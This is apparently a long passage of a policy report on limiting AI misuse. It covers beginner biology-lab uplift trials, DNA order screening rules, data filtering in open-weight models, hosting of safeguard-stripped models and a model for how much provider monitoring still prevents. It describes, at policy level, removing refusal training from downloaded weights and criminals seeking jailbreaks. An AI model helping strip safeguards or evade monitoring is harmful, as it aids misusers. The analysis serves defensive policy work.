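Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for using Claude from an unsupported country, which is far easier to establish than a user's purpose. Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot reliably tell good intentions from bad in this kind of research, and that providers should offer their models' strongest biological capabilities only to vetted users.

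The classifiers exist mainly to stop beginners from getting help with known biological weapons, but none of the five cases involved a beginner planning an attack.

### 153 beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on whether AI helps beginners with this kind of laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone.

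The tasks were safe stand-ins for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and the judges did not know who had used AI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured what they could teach a beginner rather than what a provider would have allowed.

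Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group. That difference narrowly missed significance, but it became significant when Hong and colleagues counted only people who had attended nearly every session. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it.

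Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. These figures make a large effect unlikely, but the models could have helped quite a lot or slightly hindered. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because videos show how to do the work by hand.

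The trial could easily have missed a real benefit because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but far fewer did. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the share who finished from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

In other ways the trial was easier than a real project. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain their own materials and worked on separate tasks instead of one continuous process. Success in the trial therefore doesn't show that someone could complete a whole project alone.

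### Why newer models might help more

The models in the trial, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, are now well over a year old, which matters because some of the failures came from bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND.

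One task began with a planning step on a computer. The notebooks showed that only 29 people in the AI group entered the practical stage with a plan that could work. If the 12 people who succeeded were all among those 29, the success rate at the practical stage was as high as 41%. The original analysis suggested that 56 people had got the planning right, which put the rate at 21% and made it seem that most had failed for lack of practical skill.

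This figure may overstate how well beginners in general would do, since people who recognise a sound plan may also be better in the laboratory. Even so, the models' mistakes explain part of the trial's disappointing result. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, but did not test whether people using the newer models succeed more often.

Beginners had gained much more from AI in work done entirely on computers. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that the study had 57 beginners and used models including o3 and Claude Opus 4. Hong and colleagues used models of the same generation, so the gap between a factor of four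 and a factor of 1.4 is probably due more to the tasks than to the models. Most of the earlier human studies listed in the framework paper found no significant benefit, but several had ten participants or fewer.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the AI developer Reflection, describes a newer trial. Participants played a beginner and wrote a hypothetical plan for a biological weapon with help from either Reflection's Beam or Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. Those using Beam scored lower. The trial was small and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, so it is weak evidence of what either group could have made. Reflection has only begun laboratory trials, and nobody appears to have published one for 2026 models on the scale of the 2025 experiment.

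Reflection's choice of comparison accounts for displacement. If a misuser can already download Kimi K3, releasing Beam adds danger only to the extent that Beam helps them more than Kimi K3 does. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but it lets every later developer use the most dangerous model already available as the standard.

Some biologists think that beginners' lack of practical skill is a weaker safeguard than people assume. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. In the 2025 trial, five of the 76 people with no AI and no teacher completed the core tasks in eight weeks, which gives some support to both this view and its opponents.

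### What open-weight models will answer

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a government evaluation, reports that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American closed models, but less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison. CAISI left the American models' public safeguards switched on and ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, as any well-equipped user could.

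The test probably understates the difference, since CAISI used GLM-5.2 with its refusal training intact, which a user can remove. But CAISI scored only whether a model answered and how much detail it gave, not whether the answer was right. A model that confidently gives a beginner wrong instructions would do badly on this test but still be of little use to an attacker.

However, GLM-5.2 does well on science questions. It scored 91.4% on graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, compared with 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for GPT-5.5. On a harder set, it scored 74.5%, while both American models scored about 79%. CAISI judged it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, four months after the laboratory trial ended. The trial's fairly reassuring result therefore applies to models that are weaker overall than GLM-5.2, which anyone can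 now download.

Closed models refuse harmful requests partly because of the classifiers around them. SecureBio tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version without its classifiers rarely refused requests in one test of biological misuse, while versions with the full safeguards refused every time. OpenAI then retrained or adjusted the model so that it also refused without the classifiers, but someone with the weights could undo that. Leaving biological material out of a model's training data would be harder for a user to reverse.

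Monitoring can still keep misusers from getting the best biological advice. But the advice they can get elsewhere is probably better than what the beginners had in 2025, and nobody has measured how much the gap between that advice and the best matters in a laboratory.

### How a company checks a DNA order

Biologists have ordered synthetic DNA for decades. The customer sends a company the sequence of letters that specifies the molecule, and the company makes and ships the DNA. Manufacturers can now produce much longer pieces than they used to, and scientists can assemble these into genes or even the complete genome of a virus.

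Screening covers both the order and the buyer. Software compares the order with a list of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The company also runs a know-your-customer check to establish who the buyer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the order. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, guidance from the US health department's preparedness office, recommends verifying everyone who will receive a sequence of concern and keeping a record of each transfer.

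Screening DNA orders works the same way whether the customer got advice from Claude, a downloaded model or a textbook, because the company examines only the order. It also applies to experts who need no advice. ARI's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026), a briefing from an American advocacy group, estimates that about 100,000 people can already engineer pandemic viruses. That figure can only be rough, but monitoring chatbots would do little to stop any of them from doing so.

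A seller can also learn more from a DNA order than from an order for chemicals. The DNA sequence shows what the customer will receive, whereas a farmer and a bomber would order the same fertiliser. Attackers are so rare that nearly every flagged DNA order will still come from an honest researcher. But the company can usually contact the researcher's employer, laboratory or biosafety officer, so a wrong flag is easier to clear up than one on an anonymous chatbot account.

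The scientists in Anthropic's report would be harder to stop. A state-backed institute may well pass a customer check, and the bird flu group probably already had samples of the virus. Screening is most useful against people without institutional backing, who might also gain the most from a model's advice.

### Who screens without being told to

Companies began screening DNA orders voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA and showed that the technology could be misused. Private firms developed screening software in the mid-2000s. As of January 2026, the law still did not require American suppliers to use it.

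The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members agree to screen orders, has long said that its members hold about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. This is the industry's own estimate, and it measures capacity rather than the number of companies, so many small suppliers could be outside the group. Emily Leproust, chief executive of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, told ARI's readers that the vast majority of suppliers are "good actors" but some are not.

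Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. They want more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want to keep buyers from working out which suppliers might let an order through. The arithmetic shows why that last aim matters. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen and 90% of those recognise a dangerous order:

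- A buyer who picks a supplier at random meets an effective check 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time.
- A buyer who knows which suppliers don't screen never meets one.

Voluntary screening by the companies that sell most synthetic DNA therefore hinders careless buyers far more than careful ones. Limits on cold medicine sales similarly affected small methamphetamine producers but not large ones.

### The rules in late 2026

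NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the national screening policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has approved, and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers by trying to get past their checks. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years.

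Suppliers and the approved screening programs must also report suspicious orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. As with the chemical supplier in Texas, a report lets investigators find a buyer who has already gone to another supplier.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). But he doubts NIST will get enough money to do so much work so quickly. A future president could also revise the policy, since it is not a law.

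The policy's biggest gap is that it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that sells to both federally funded and private customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, as the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt hopes. One that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening and can undercut competitors that do. An attacker is unlikely to hold a federal grant, so the policy's effect on attackers depends almost entirely on how many suppliers choose to screen every customer.

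Congress could close this gap with S. 3741, a Senate bill that would have the Secretary of Commerce require DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers. Senator Cotton's office lists Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks among the bill's supporters. These companies already pay for screening or expect to, so a law that made their rivals pay for it too would help them commercially as well as making DNA sales safer. A related House bill went to committee on 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Neither bill had become law by mid-November, and NTI was urging Congress to pass a combined version in 2027. California has also considered a bill, but The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* argues that buyers could easily get round a patchwork of state rules.

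The British government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed binding screening rules as part of a wider Biotech Act, which needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to screen orders to sell to American customers. Those suppliers would have a stronger incentive to comply than Chinese precursor exporters, who mainly lose sales by complying.

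### Suppliers abroad and machines in the laboratory

As with chemical controls, a buyer refused by one DNA supplier could look for another in a country with no screening rules. But switching suppliers is slower than switching AI models, because the buyer has to find a willing company, pay it and wait for a parcel. Each attempt also gives someone a chance to report the buyer, and a government can later bring a careless supplier under its rules.

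Desktop synthesisers could weaken this advantage because they make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, where no outside company sees each order. The new American policy requires these machines to block any job that an approved screening program has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This check resembles the classifiers that AI companies run, except that the maker builds it into equipment the customer owns.

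However, the requirement applies only to new machines. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told Science that many older machines are still in use and could be misused. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back old machines or offer trade-ins but doesn't require it. The number of machines without screening should fall as laboratories replace them, unless other countries keep selling new ones without it.

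Gronvall also warns that synthetic DNA is only one route to a dangerous pathogen, so even complete screening would leave others open. She wants governments to spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which would help in any pandemic, whether natural, accidental or deliberate.

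## Controls on open-weight models: training data, download sites and rented computers

Several companies have some control over whether an open-weight model is misused, though often less than the provider of a closed model has. The developer decides what to train the model on and when to publish the weights, and a website stores the files. Someone who wants to misuse the model but lacks powerful computers must rent them or pay a firm to run it.

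### Leaving biology out of the training text

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, but a developer can instead keep dangerous material out of the training text so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with biological threats in *Deep Ignorance*, training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on text filtered in several stages. The filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of biological threats without making them worse at unrelated subjects.

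The researchers then acted as attackers and trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens (roughly 225 million words) of text about biological threats. The models improved but still scored well below an unfiltered model, according to the lead author's summary (O'Brien, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*). They withstood as many as 10,000 steps of this training, whereas safeguards added to a finished model usually fail within a few dozen steps.

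A model trained on filtered data can still use the missing information if someone supplies it, for example through a search tool. The user then has to find the right documents, which is probably harder for a beginner than for a trained biologist.

The models in the experiment were also small. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is about 400 times as large. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work by Rathi and Radford suggesting that filtering removes more ability from larger models, but the largest model Rathi and Radford tested had only 1.8 billion parameters. Some developers of biological models already rely on filtering. The makers of Evo 2, which is trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms before anyone had tested how much retraining would restore the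 missing ability in models of this kind.

Deciding what to remove from training data is also difficult. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so deleting whole documents discards more useful text than filtering out individual tokens.

Developers may be able to do more than leave material out of the training data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained a model on filtered text and periodically adjusted it to make it worse at predicting medical writing. An attacker would then need more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone to bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one. This model had a billion parameters, so it is even further from the size of Kimi K3.

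### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried a form of data removal on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. During development, it noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws kept rising as training continued. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It removed both from the training of the version it released but kept ordinary programming tasks.

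Moonshot then compared models on an in-house test of exploiting recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. Constantin (2026) reports the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
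| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But without the removal, K3.1 Pro's success rate would have been 57.2 percentage points higher than K3's, and the removal cut that gain by only 9.5 points, or about a sixth. An attacker with the released model would still succeed at about four out of five such tasks.

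Timing may explain part of the difference from the biology experiments. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the text before training began. Moonshot's announcement on its Kimi website describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with further training, so whatever K3 had already learned about security stayed in the model.

The subject of the filtered data probably matters more than how early the developer filters it. Finding a software flaw to exploit it takes much the same skill as finding it to fix it, so a model that is good at programming will learn a lot about hacking even if nobody teaches it. Knowledge of a particular pathogen is easier to separate from the rest of what a model learns, so filtering will probably work better against biological weapons than against hacking.

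Substitution also limits the benefit, because anyone disappointed by K3.1 Pro can download the DeepSeek model, which scored 85.7%. Moonshot's restraint therefore lowered the best score among these downloadable models by at most 4.8 points, from 90.5% to 85.7%. Even if Moonshot had cut K3.1 Pro's score to zero, the best score would have fallen no further unless DeepSeek had also cut its model's score.

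Moonshot says it does not want open-weight models to set new records in hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. If every open-weight developer followed this rule, defenders could count on at least three months with better tools. The rule is voluntary, so it protects defenders only as long as the most capable open-weight developer follows it.

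### Copying answers from closed models

Distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one, may be helping open-weight models catch up with closed ones. It can be quicker and cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

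This gives closed-model providers another reason to monitor their users. A company that spots accounts collecting answers in bulk can ban them and may slow a competitor down. But this misuse, like fraud, is hard to recognise because each request can look ordinary.

Blocking a model's harmful answers might also keep dangerous skills out of other models trained on its answers. Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly at exploiting software flaws. The Decoder suggests that, if Moonshot did train it on Claude's answers, few of those answers would have covered advanced hacking, because Anthropic's classifiers block such requests. Moonshot may instead have put little effort into teaching the model to hack.

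Even if the explanation is right, the protection did not last. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro 99 days after K3, and the new model scored more than twice as high on the in-house test. Moonshot attributes the rise to its own training. Distillation could have given Moonshot a stronger general model to start from, but we can't tell from the scores how many months that saved.

### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

A developer's last chance to control a model is when it decides whether to publish the weights. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced a staged release of GLM-5.3, citing the risk of misuse. Selected security partners tested the model first, under controlled conditions. Other users then got access through Z.ai's service, and Z.ai published the weights on 28 August.

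For those two weeks, GLM-5.3 was in effect a closed model, so Z.ai could have refused customers or monitored what they did. The delay made up about a tenth of the 143 days between the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. A longer delay would have given defenders more time, but it would have put Z.ai at some disadvantage because rivals could have released their own models in the meantime.

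Testing is useful only if a bad result can change the decision to release the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) proposes three outcomes. The developer releases a low-risk model in full. It can release a riskier model in stages, or allow only approved people to download it. If a model crosses a "red line", the developer doesn't publish it until it has been reassessed. The paper presents the release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, but this praise is not independent, because three of the authors work for Z.ai. The others work for Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation.

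Their framework also changes what a developer should test. A closed model's risk depends on the whole service, including its classifiers and bans, while an open-weight model should be judged by the most that a skilled, well-funded team could do with it after modifying it. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

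OpenAI ran a test of this kind in 2025, when it delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, describes how the company trained the model to perform malicious tasks. The company concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than models already available, and released it. Within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable test results.

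Comparing each model with what is already available can also let risk build up gradually. Suppose every release is 5% more capable than the last at some dangerous task, and every developer considers 5% acceptable. After ten releases, the best model would be about 63% more capable, although nobody had approved an increase that large. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers also review the cumulative trend.

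### What Hugging Face removes

Most people get open-weight models from a few websites, and Hugging Face is the most important. Its rules ban content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Hugging Face can remove a model or close the uploader's account.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for cyberattacks. But *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the same uploader still offered other altered models, including another version of GLM-5.3 and one based on Kimi K3.1. In July, the site had hosted more than 6,500 models with labels indicating that their safeguards had been removed, and many were still there in November. Some of the remaining models, from other uploaders, were also advertised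 for attacks. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and not the others.

The word "designed" makes the rule hard to apply. A model without safeguards will help a criminal, but also a security tester or a novelist who is tired of refusals. The developer of one tool for altering models told Stokel-Walker that the tool merely creates an "answering machine". Hugging Face can act against a model that its uploader describes as a weapon, but the uploader can change the description without changing the model.

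Hugging Face could find dangerous files more easily if they contained something recognisable. In November a security researcher scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on the site for hidden malware and found five malicious ones. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that people had downloaded them 2,428 times before the site disabled them, and that a copy of one was still available elsewhere. This kind of scan can't reveal what the user of an altered model intends to do.

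Removing more altered models would mainly hinder people who cannot alter one themselves. Uploaders could also move the files to another site, as many did after Civitai banned models of real people. The largest models would be harder to move. The scan covered 226,310 repositories in a format popular for running models at home, and they averaged about 11 gigabytes each. Even compressed, Kimi K3 is about 1,400 gigabytes, more than 120 times that size. Few websites would store such a file and send it to strangers for free. File-sharing networks could still distribute it, but more slowly, and a Chinese site such as ModelScope could host it without Hugging Face's agreement.

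Download sites could also check the identity of people downloading models. Tse and colleagues consider know-your-customer checks by these sites, and by companies that run models for others, among the main controls left once a developer has published the weights. Identity checks on all 3.27 million repositories would burden many honest users for little benefit. Checks on only the few dozen most capable models would be more practical, though an approved user could still pass on a copy.

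### Running a model with 2.8 trillion parameters

Someone who has downloaded Kimi K3 still needs computers that can hold it. The model uses only 16 of its 896 specialised parts, or "experts", at a time, according to SemiAnalysis, but which ones it needs keeps changing, so for good speed all of them should be in fast memory. A rough calculation gives the size of the obstacle, assuming chips with 80 gigabytes of memory that cost $25,000 each to buy or $3 an hour to rent:

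- **Memory:** 2.8 trillion parameters at half a byte each, a common level of compression, take up 1,400 gigabytes.
- **Chips:** 1,400 ÷ 80 = 17.5, so at least 18 chips.
- **Buying:** 18 × $25,000 = $450,000, plus the servers and electricity.
- **Renting:** 18 × $3 = $54 an hour, or about $9,100 for a week.

Newer chips have more memory, so fewer would be enough, and a user willing to wait longer for output could keep part of the model in slower storage. Even so, hardly anyone can run Kimi K3 well at home. A model with 6.9 billion parameters, like those in the biology experiments, needs only about 3.5 gigabytes of memory and runs on a laptop.

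Many criminals can afford to rent computers. The thief in Anthropic's report who wanted at least $1.5 million for one victim's data could have paid for a week of computing with less than 1% of that. The cost of computing therefore rarely prevents serious misuse, but it does force most people who want to use the largest models to rent from a company.

| Way of running Kimi K3 | What the user needs | What an outside company can see |
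|---|---|---|
| Own computers | About $450,000 and technical skill | Nothing |
| Rented computers | About $54 an hour and technical skill | The customer, the payments and the amount of computing |
| A hosting firm's service | An account | The customer, the requests and the answers |

A hosting firm could apply nearly all of OpenAI's checks, but few seem to try hard. None of the companies that hosted GLM-5.3 for Epoch AI stopped it from building attacks on Firefox. Hosts compete on price, but checks cost money and put off customers who value privacy.

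Developers could use their licences to require such checks. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 already imposes commercial obligations on some companies that sell access to the model. A developer could add a duty to screen for misuse, which would be easier to enforce against a hosting firm than against an anonymous criminal because the firm can be identified and has revenue to lose.

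A company that rents out computers without running the model for the customer usually can't see what the customer does with them, but it can still find out who the customer is. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump took office a year later and revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement.

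The proposal would have done little against the misuse of open-weight models. It did not cover American customers, and its reporting duty applied to people who train large models, while a misuser only has to run a model that someone else has trained. An order for eighteen rented chips would look like one from any small software company. Verified identities would mostly help the police after an attack, if they could trace it to a particular rented computer.

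Wider rules would also push some misuse elsewhere, because a refused customer could rent from a cloud company in another country or break into somebody else's cloud account, as hackers already do to get access to Claude. But far fewer places have 18 suitable chips to spare than offer a file to download, and chips can't be copied. If governments want to control the use of the largest open-weight models, computing power is a better candidate for restriction than the weights. That advantage will shrink if smaller models become good enough for the same crimes.

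### Which laws reach which developers

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Companies that publish the weights of the most capable models must still meet the Act's safety duties. A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply, and Özcan and colleagues note that it concentrates on safeguards before release.

| Place | Developers covered | Main duties |
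|---|---|---|
| European Union | Those offering the most capable models there, open or closed | Testing, incident reports and security |
| California | Large developers of leading models | Published safety plans, and incident reports within 15 days |
| New York, from January 2027 | Developers of leading models with revenue above $500 million | Published safety plans, and incident reports within 72 hours |
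| China | Companies offering generative AI to the public | Mostly control of content, intellectual property and users' rights |

These laws mostly require developers to test, report and explain. According to Tse and colleagues, there is still no agreed level of risk above which a developer should not publish a model's weights. The revenue threshold in New York's law could also exempt a small company with a very capable model.

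Under the European rules, someone who significantly changes a model's abilities or risks can also become legally responsible as its provider. That could cover a person who strips the safeguards from a leading model and publishes the result, but the rule would be difficult to enforce against an anonymous account on Hugging Face.

The United States has few ways to make Chinese developers comply, so some proposals focus on American users and companies. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American ones. They were concerned mainly about the security of organisations that rely on Chinese models. Their proposals would not stop a criminal from downloading a Chinese model, and better American open-weight models could give misusers more models to choose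 from.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that the government could outlaw open-weight models that fail a safety assessment and enforce the ban through American download sites and cloud companies. Some criminals would still get the banned models, but the article compares the ban to gun laws, which can save lives without disarming everyone.

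The comparison is reasonable for the largest models, which most people can run only with a company's help. It is weaker for a model that fits on a laptop, since a user needs to download it only once. A ban would also require the government to act quickly, because removing a model from American sites a month after its release would leave the copies already downloaded in circulation.

### What restrictions would cost

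Restricting open-weight models would mostly hurt honest users. A hospital can run one on its own computers to avoid sending patients' records to an AI company. Researchers who study how a model works internally often need its weights, which developers of closed models rarely share. People can also adapt an open-weight model to a language that large companies neglect, or use it where the internet connection is poor.

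Open-weight models also increase competition. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on communications policy, concludes in its report on open weights that these models let organisations with less money take part in AI development and reduce a few large companies' control of the market. Their economic value is hard to measure. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to countries' economic output in the long run, but found little research on open-weight models.

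Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate its breach, and Moonshot argues that these models help teams check old software that rarely gets a security review.

Most of these benefits don't depend on information about how to make a virus more dangerous. A hospital or a translator would lose very little if developers filtered that information out of the training data, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of performance on unrelated tasks. A ban on publishing weights would remove all the benefits, so data filtering usually sacrifices less where it works.

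Hacking is the hard case because defenders need much the same skills as attackers. When Moonshot removed security data from K3.1 Pro's training data, the model became less useful both to criminals and to volunteers looking for flaws in their own software. A developer might be able to train a dangerous ability into a separate part of the model, leave that part out of the public release, and give it only to vetted defenders. Tse and colleagues report that researchers have so far made this work only in small models.

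## Calculating how much misuse monitoring still prevents

Whether open-weight models are worth restricting depends partly on how much misuse monitoring still prevents while people can download them. Nobody has measured that, but a formula can show what the answer depends on. The one below is only an illustration, and its values are assumptions:

P = a × d × [1 − (1 − t) × w × r]

P is the share of misuse that monitoring prevents, out of all the misuse that would otherwise have succeeded. The other letters stand for:

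- **a:** the share of misusers who start on a monitored service
- **d:** the chance that the provider blocks them
- **t:** the chance that detection leads someone else, such as the police or a warned victim, to stop them
- **w:** the chance that a blocked user switches to a substitute
- **r:** the substitute's success rate, as a share of the monitored model's

Multiplying a by d gives the share of misusers whom providers block. The term in brackets removes those who still succeed because nobody else stops them, they switch to a substitute, and the substitute works.

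### Before and after a comparable open-weight model

Suppose only closed models are good at some harmful task, and then an open-weight model nearly catches up. More misusers then start with the open-weight model, and more of those blocked elsewhere switch to it.

| | a | d | t | w | r | Misuse prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 51% |
| After | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 11% |

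- **Before:** 0.9 × 0.6 × [1 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3] = 0.54 × 0.946 = 0.51
- **After:** 0.5 × 0.6 × [1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9] = 0.30 × 0.352 = 0.11

Monitoring loses about four-fifths of its effect, even though the provider is just as good at blocking in both cases. Switching reduces the effect more than the change in where people start. Monitoring would still prevent 28% of misuse if only a had fallen, compared with 19% if only w and r had risen.

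Because w and r are multiplied, monitoring keeps most of its effect if either is low. It prevents 42% of misuse if blocked users switch readily but the substitute is poor, and 45% if the substitute is good but few users switch.

Reports to the police and warnings to victims become more valuable as substitutes improve. Raising t from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.3 percentage points before the open-weight model catches up and 2.2 points afterwards. If every blocked user switched to a perfect substitute, the formula would reduce to a × d × t, or 3%, all of it from people being stopped after detection.

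The 11% result is imprecise. If w could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1 and r anywhere from 0.6 to 1, the result would range from 22% down to 3%.

### A novice, a criminal and a state agency

One set of values can't describe everyone who misuses AI. The next table compares three kinds of user when capable open-weight models are available.

| User | a | d | t | w | r | Misuse prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
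| Novice | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 48% |
| Skilled criminal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 9% |
| State agency | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 2% |

Changing one value at a time by 0.1 in monitoring's favour shows which matters most.

For novices, raising d from 0.7 to 0.8 increases the misuse prevented from 48% to 55%, because few blocked novices get far with a substitute.

For the skilled criminal, r affects the result slightly more than the other inputs do. Lowering r from 0.8 to 0.7 raises the share of misuse that monitoring prevents from 9% to 11%. But r can also vary widely because it depends on the capability lag. For a task at which open-weight models are still poor, with an r of 0.3, monitoring would prevent 19%.

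For the state agency, t matters most, again by a small margin. Blocking more of the agency's requests achieves little, because it can always switch to another model and its own staff can do much of what a model does. Raising t from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the total share of misuse prevented from 2% to 4%. Arrests are unlikely, but a ministry that is warned can change its passwords.

The overall effect depends on what share of the harm each group causes. If novices cause 80% of it, criminals 15% and state agencies 5%, monitoring prevents 40% of the total. If the shares are 20%, 60% and 20%, the same monitoring prevents 15%.

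Forum discussions give some support to the low w and r for novices. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, searched cybercrime forums for discussions of AI, found 97,895 threads from November 2022 to December 2025, and read about 3,200 of them closely. From late 2024, users complained that ways around the safeguards of mainstream chatbots were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. Some turned to open-weight models on their own computers, but these were generally slower, far less useful and demanding to run. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards hinder beginners.

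They also found that beginners got little out of AI and mostly relied on ready-made scripts, so preventing 48% of novice misuse would prevent only a small amount in absolute terms. Their later data end on 10 July 2026, soon after GLM-5.2 came out and before GLM-5.3, so the complaints about open-weight models may already be out of date. Hacking forums also provide little evidence about organised crime or state agencies.

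Neither download counts nor forum listings measure w, the share of blocked users who switch. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 25 uncensored models with more than a million downloads each, which might suggest a much higher w, but most of those downloads may have nothing to do with crime. The paper also found only 32 listings related to such models on three underground forums, but a single criminal service can reach many users.

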